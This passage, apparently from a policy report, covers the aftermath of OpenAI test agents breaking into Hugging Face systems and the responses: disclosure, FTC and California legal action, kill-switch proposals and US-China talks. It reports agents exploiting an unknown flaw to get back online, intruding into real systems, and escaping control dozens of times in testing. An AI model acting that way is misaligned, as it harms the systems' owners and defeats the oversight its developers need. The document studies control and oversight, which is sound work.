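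In August, OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and none is among the announcements from 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* news page. The April 2025 thresholds therefore apparently still apply. OpenAI has set out its newer precautions in separate posts, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which precautions are binding commitments and which are only current practice.

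### Protecting the target

Patching a software flaw stops both criminals and agents from using it. It is less useful against stolen passwords, and it can't fix a flaw that nobody knows about, such as the one OpenAI's agents used to get back online in July.

Defenders can detect an intrusion without knowing who the intruder is. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents before it knew they belonged to an AI company. Motive mattered only afterwards, because it affects whether the right response is to arrest a criminal, retrain a model or complain to a foreign government.

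Incident reports help other organisations look for the same problem. Axios reports that Anthropic reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its own models had broken into real systems. Under OpenAI's current policy, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the company investigates failed safeguards even if they caused no harm. But people suing the company can also use such reports, so its lawyers have a reason to want fewer of them.

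### Governments turn to control

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). That power lets it examine how a company controls its models without having to show that any criminal used them.

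California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers risky. According to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of developing and testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

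*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of every incident. The number is hard to interpret without those details, because it could include both agents that briefly ignored an instruction and agents that broke into another company. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces this problem, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but the case is the clearest official response based on a company's control of its own agents, since it involves no human attacker.

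Several American politicians want a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous system to slow down or stop. Senator John Kennedy's alternative would leave the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order that month telling state officials to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models and check regularly that it works. Stan reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough, partly because large models run in many data centres and their developer may not control all of them. A developer's switch also couldn't stop an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer.

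The United States and China have also begun to discuss control of AI. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, China said in its account that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

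These statements do not commit either country to a particular safeguard. The incident channel may be more useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack, provided the company had noticed the break-in.

### Where precautions conflict

Defenders need many of the skills that make a model dangerous. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, a person who finds a flaw can either exploit it or repair it. A model that refuses all such work would not protect anyone from attackers who use a less restricted model. Trusted access makes it easier to help defenders while limiting misuse, but it creates a control problem. Defenders will want to give a capable agent wide access to the systems it protects, so an agent that overstepped its limits would already be inside them. OpenAI expects AI models to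 do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

Testing creates a similar difficulty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluating models without underestimating their full capabilities among the usual commitments. For a hacking test, this often means switching off blocking systems and the model's refusals, because otherwise a low score might mean only that the model declined to try. But a strong model is then told to attack something while under fewer restraints than any customer's model would be.

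A developer can reduce this danger by treating the two kinds of safeguard separately. Refusals exist mainly to stop malicious users, and the people running the test should not be malicious. The developer can therefore switch refusals off during the test and add isolation and monitoring to compensate. OpenAI did not have enough isolation or monitoring in July.

Calling the problem "cyber" may also put the wrong people in charge of it. Security engineers know how to close a hole in a network, but most do not study why a model went looking for one. When OpenAI first responded in July, for example, managers treated the failure of Artifactory as an ordinary security problem. Alignment researchers could make the opposite mistake and spend weeks studying a model's motives while the hole stayed open.

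It is unclear who had overall responsibility at OpenAI that month. The Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Since August, the most serious monitoring alerts have gone to the safety, security and research teams at the same time.
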